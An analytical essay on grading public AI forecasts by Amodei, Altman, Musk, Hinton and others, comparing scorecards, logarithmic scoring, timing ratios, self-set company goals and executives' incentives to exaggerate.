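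log₂(0.75/0.35) = 1.1 bits

of credit over him. Greenblatt reckons that he would have gained a little over one bit himself. One bit means giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the other person did, so it takes several such misses to show that someone forecasts badly.

### Powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations on AI policy and said in a blog post about them that it expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt, in a later analysis for Redwood Research, found weaker wording elsewhere. The submission said that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which the blog post cites, said that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In a talk on 10 March, Amodei gave "70 or 80 percent confidence" to roughly this level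 of AI within two to four years, or by March 2029 at the latest. Someone grading the blog post will treat its claim as a forecast of 50% or more, but the essay makes almost no claim that can be graded.

Anthropic defines powerful AI as AI that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can do whatever a remote worker does on a computer, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. Greenblatt turns this into three tests: whether AI could do practically all AI research, practically all the remote scientific work at most companies, and the vast majority of office jobs that people can do from home. He would call the prediction clearly false if AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027.

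The evidence so far is mixed. In his essay, Amodei says that powerful AI can prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, but that AI remains "remarkably bad" at writing. He also reports, in *AI #191*, that 58% of Anthropic's staff expect Claude to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2027. A large minority do not, although their company's forecast would make such a discovery likely.

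Greenblatt wanted something he could check before 2027, so he worked out how AI would have to progress for Anthropic to be right. Research engineers would have to work almost three times as fast with AI by June 2026 and five times as fast by September, and AI would have to do practically all of their work by December. He expected them to work about 1.75 times as fast by the end of the year. He also estimated that even a tenfold speedup of engineers might make overall AI progress only 70% faster. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, is therefore closer to the progress Anthropic's prediction required than to Greenblatt's own forecast. But his conversion from engineering speed to overall progress is a guess, and METR's estimate had a wide range.

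He gave the prediction a 6% chance and assumed that Anthropic meant about 50%. If powerful AI arrives on time, Anthropic will have given that outcome 8.3 times the probability he did (about three bits), which would be strong evidence against his judgement. If it doesn't, he will have given that outcome 1.9 times the probability Anthropic did (about 0.9 bits), which would be only modest evidence against Anthropic's.

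### Agents at work and AI smarter than any human

In a January 2025 blog post, Altman wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and materially change what companies produce. An agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. The word "may" again makes the prediction hard to count as wrong. On a generous reading, only a few companies had to give agents real work, and the teams at Anthropic where AI wrote 90% of the code would count. A more demanding reading requires companies in general to have produced noticeably more, and by October 2026 there was still no large effect on GDP or employment.

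Graders have accordingly disagreed about Altman's prediction. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that scores public predictions, marks it as missed, while Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) gives it partial credit. The delay was short, at least in software. Agents started 17% of proposed changes on GitHub in March 2026, and Tom's Hardware reports that the number of code changes saved there grew sixfold in a year, though more changes don't necessarily mean more or better products.

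Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Whether he was right depends on what "more intelligent" means. If being better at one hard subject is enough, chess computers met that standard in 1997. If the subject has to be mathematics, the proofs of autumn 2026 would mean AI met it 9 to 11 months after his deadline. If AI has to be better than everyone at everything, its bad writing is enough to show that the prediction has not yet come true.

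He has also moved his predicted date. *2025 in AI predictions* lists a later statement that superintelligence would come in 2025 or "next year for sure". Suppose Daniel says every January that an event will happen by December, and it happens in the fifth year. Counting every statement gives four misses and one hit, counting only the latest gives one hit and no misses, and counting only the first gives a forecast that was four years too early.

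Musk did attach a probability to one claim, saying that AI would "100%" exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. If he is wrong, his logarithmic score for that prediction will be minus infinity.

### Two verdicts on the same executives

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic over the previous 18 months, while most other groups had expected slower progress than occurred. His rule of thumb is that what leaders said would happen in six months happened in six to 18 months. The record looks much worse in the AI Forecast Ledger, which listed 11 forecasts on 4 September 2026. Five had been settled, and one of those was correct.

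The difference is partly due to who made the forecasts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, made the one hit when he bet that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton made one of the four misses. Amodei, Altman and Musk made the other three, so the executives had no hits in three predictions.

Todd and the Ledger also cover different subjects. Todd draws heavily on test scores, revenue and mathematics, where AI beat most forecasts. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had passed $100 billion by July. Three of the Ledger's four misses are about work: radiologists, programmers and agents in the workforce. Companies take time to reorganise around a new tool, so a prediction about jobs can fail even after the AI has passed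 every relevant test. Todd says that he and most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right.

Even on test scores, his verdict depends on which forecasters he counts. Epoch AI found that the median forecast in the 2025 AI forecasting survey, whose respondents mostly followed AI closely, was about right on most benchmarks.

The Ledger is meant to log "the loudest public predictions", and bold predictions attract more attention than cautious ones. It doesn't list Mark Zuckerberg's milder forecast in April 2025 that AI would do perhaps half the development on one of Meta's projects within a year (quoted in Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here*, 2025). People outside Meta can't easily check that forecast, but AI was writing 50% of Google's code by that autumn. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) is even more selective.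 It lists only predictions that have failed or are still open, so everyone in it has a success rate of zero, even if their other predictions came true.

A grader's choice of test can matter as much as the list. Hinton said in 2016 that within five years deep learning would do better than radiologists, and that people should stop training for the job. The Ledger grades him on whether AI displaced radiologists. The number of US radiologists grew from 30,723 to 36,024 between 2014 and 2023, so he fails that test, and his career advice was certainly bad. But hospitals could hire more radiologists even if software read scans better than they do, so the headcount doesn't test his claim about deep learning's performance.

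Hit-or-miss grading also treats early and late dates differently. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median of about 2054 for AI solving a great open problem in mathematics. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026, though mathematicians had not formally validated it when Todd wrote. Read as "by 2054", the researchers' forecast would be a hit despite being some 28 years too slow. Amodei's 90% claim is a miss by a margin of months. A ratio treats the two errors alike:

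timing ratio = actual wait ÷ predicted wait

Amodei's ratio of actual to predicted time is at least 14/4.5, or 3.1, for merged code at Anthropic. The researchers' ratio is about 0.06, which means that progress was roughly 17 times as fast as they expected. The AI Futures Project graded *AI 2027* similarly, by estimating the pace of progress instead of counting misses.

Todd's rule corresponds to a timing ratio between one and three, meaning that events take one to three times as long as predicted. "Slightly too optimistic" is a fair description when the prediction is six months ahead. But Anthropic expected powerful AI about two years after March 2025, and applying the same ratio gives a range from early 2027 to early 2031. If the delay is instead at most a year, however far ahead the prediction is, the range ends in early 2028. Todd's rule covers short predictions, so it doesn't show which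 method is right for longer ones.

The credit given for partly correct predictions can affect a score more than the predictions themselves do. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the industry that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. Its score is 57% if partial hits get half credit, 48% if they get none and 67% if they get full credit. For the 2025 report alone, the corresponding scores are 45%, 20% and 70%.

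Without stated probabilities, nobody can tell whether a low score reflects poor forecasting. Someone with perfect judgement who always names the median date will miss half the time, and someone who names the date by which they see a 20% chance should miss four times in five. If the predictions by Amodei, Altman and Musk were independent, the chance of all three missing would be about 4% if each meant 65%, and about 34% if each meant 30%. The Ledger's one hit in five is also too small a sample to support a precise rate, as it fits a long-run success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

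Todd has a stake in his verdict. In March 2025 he published an article arguing that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and many readers accused him of repeating executives' hype. He is also a member of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel and was scoring his own forecasts along with everyone else's. He openly admits errors, including giving only a 7% chance that AI would solve a great open problem in mathematics by the end of 2027. But nearly all the errors he admits are forecasts that were too slow, and those do little damage to someone whose main argument is that AGI may be near. His figures on benchmarks and revenue are easy to check and mostly support him. His judgement that executives were only a little too optimistic depends more on his own choices, because he had to decide which of their statements to count.

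### Goals that a company sets for itself

OpenAI has published goals that look like forecasts. It aimed to build an automated AI research "intern" by September 2026 and to automate AI research by March 2028. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, presented the dates as internal goals and said that the company "may be quite wrong about them". In September 2026, OpenAI said that it had met the first goal, based on its own measurements. Greenblatt points out that it is unclear to what extent the 2028 date is a prediction rather than an ambition.

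OpenAI could make success more likely without any foresight by moving staff and computing power to the project, choosing what an intern has to be able to do, and picking the tests. None of this would be dishonest, since companies set goals to direct effort.

Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the people who set the goal are good or poor forecasters. Good ones would be able to declare success 95% of the time, and poor ones 85%, because both can adjust the work or the definition. After the declaration, the chance that they are good forecasters is

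0.95/(0.95 + 0.85) = 53%

up from 50%. If OpenAI had admitted failure, the chance would have fallen to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.15), or 25%. Missing a goal that one controls is therefore much stronger evidence than meeting it.

The declaration would have been more informative if OpenAI had published the tests and a probability in advance and let an outside group do the measuring. Forecasts made by outsiders on the same day as OpenAI's would have shown whether the company knew something they didn't. Naam's less flattering reading of OpenAI's internal data shows why outside checks matter.

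Amodei also had some control over whether his 90% claim came true. Anthropic can encourage its engineers to use Claude for everything, and Greenblatt suspects that some of the AI-written share comes from staff doing so to learn and test the tool. That makes the miss on merged code slightly stronger evidence against Amodei's forecasting skill.

### Accuracy and the incentive to exaggerate

Even if Todd is right that executives were only slightly too optimistic, they may not have been saying what they believed, because exaggeration can offset a sincere error. Suppose an executive privately expects a milestone in 18 months, tells investors to expect it in nine, and sees it happen after 12. The public forecast was three months too early, while the private one was six months too late.

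The example fits the period that Todd studied. Most groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, so executives who shared that error but publicly predicted twice the pace they expected would have been nearly right. Executives who believed their own predictions because they had seen unreleased models could have had the same record. If progress had slowed in 2025, the exaggerators' predictions would have looked foolish, though the executives would have been no less honest in making them.

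Amodei judges his own record generously. He told Patel that the technology had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". He was talking about the broad trend, and that margin is reasonable for a forecast of Nobel-level AI. But if the same margin were applied to a prediction with a deadline of three to six months, almost any miss would count as a success.

Amodei's statements about the present are better evidence on incentives than his forecasts. In autumn 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the 90% prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant all the company's code, he limited it to "many teams". Redwood Research's estimate for merged code at the time was about 50%. Amodei could have asked his staff for the current figure, so poor forecasting can't explain the overstatement, though a looser way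 of counting code or careless talk on a stage could. Greenblatt notes that Amodei had reason to suggest both that his prediction had come true and that AI was advancing fast. Greenblatt puts more trust in precise figures in Anthropic's system cards, where the company has more safeguards against false statements, and asks it to publish the share of AI-written code there and explain what it counts.
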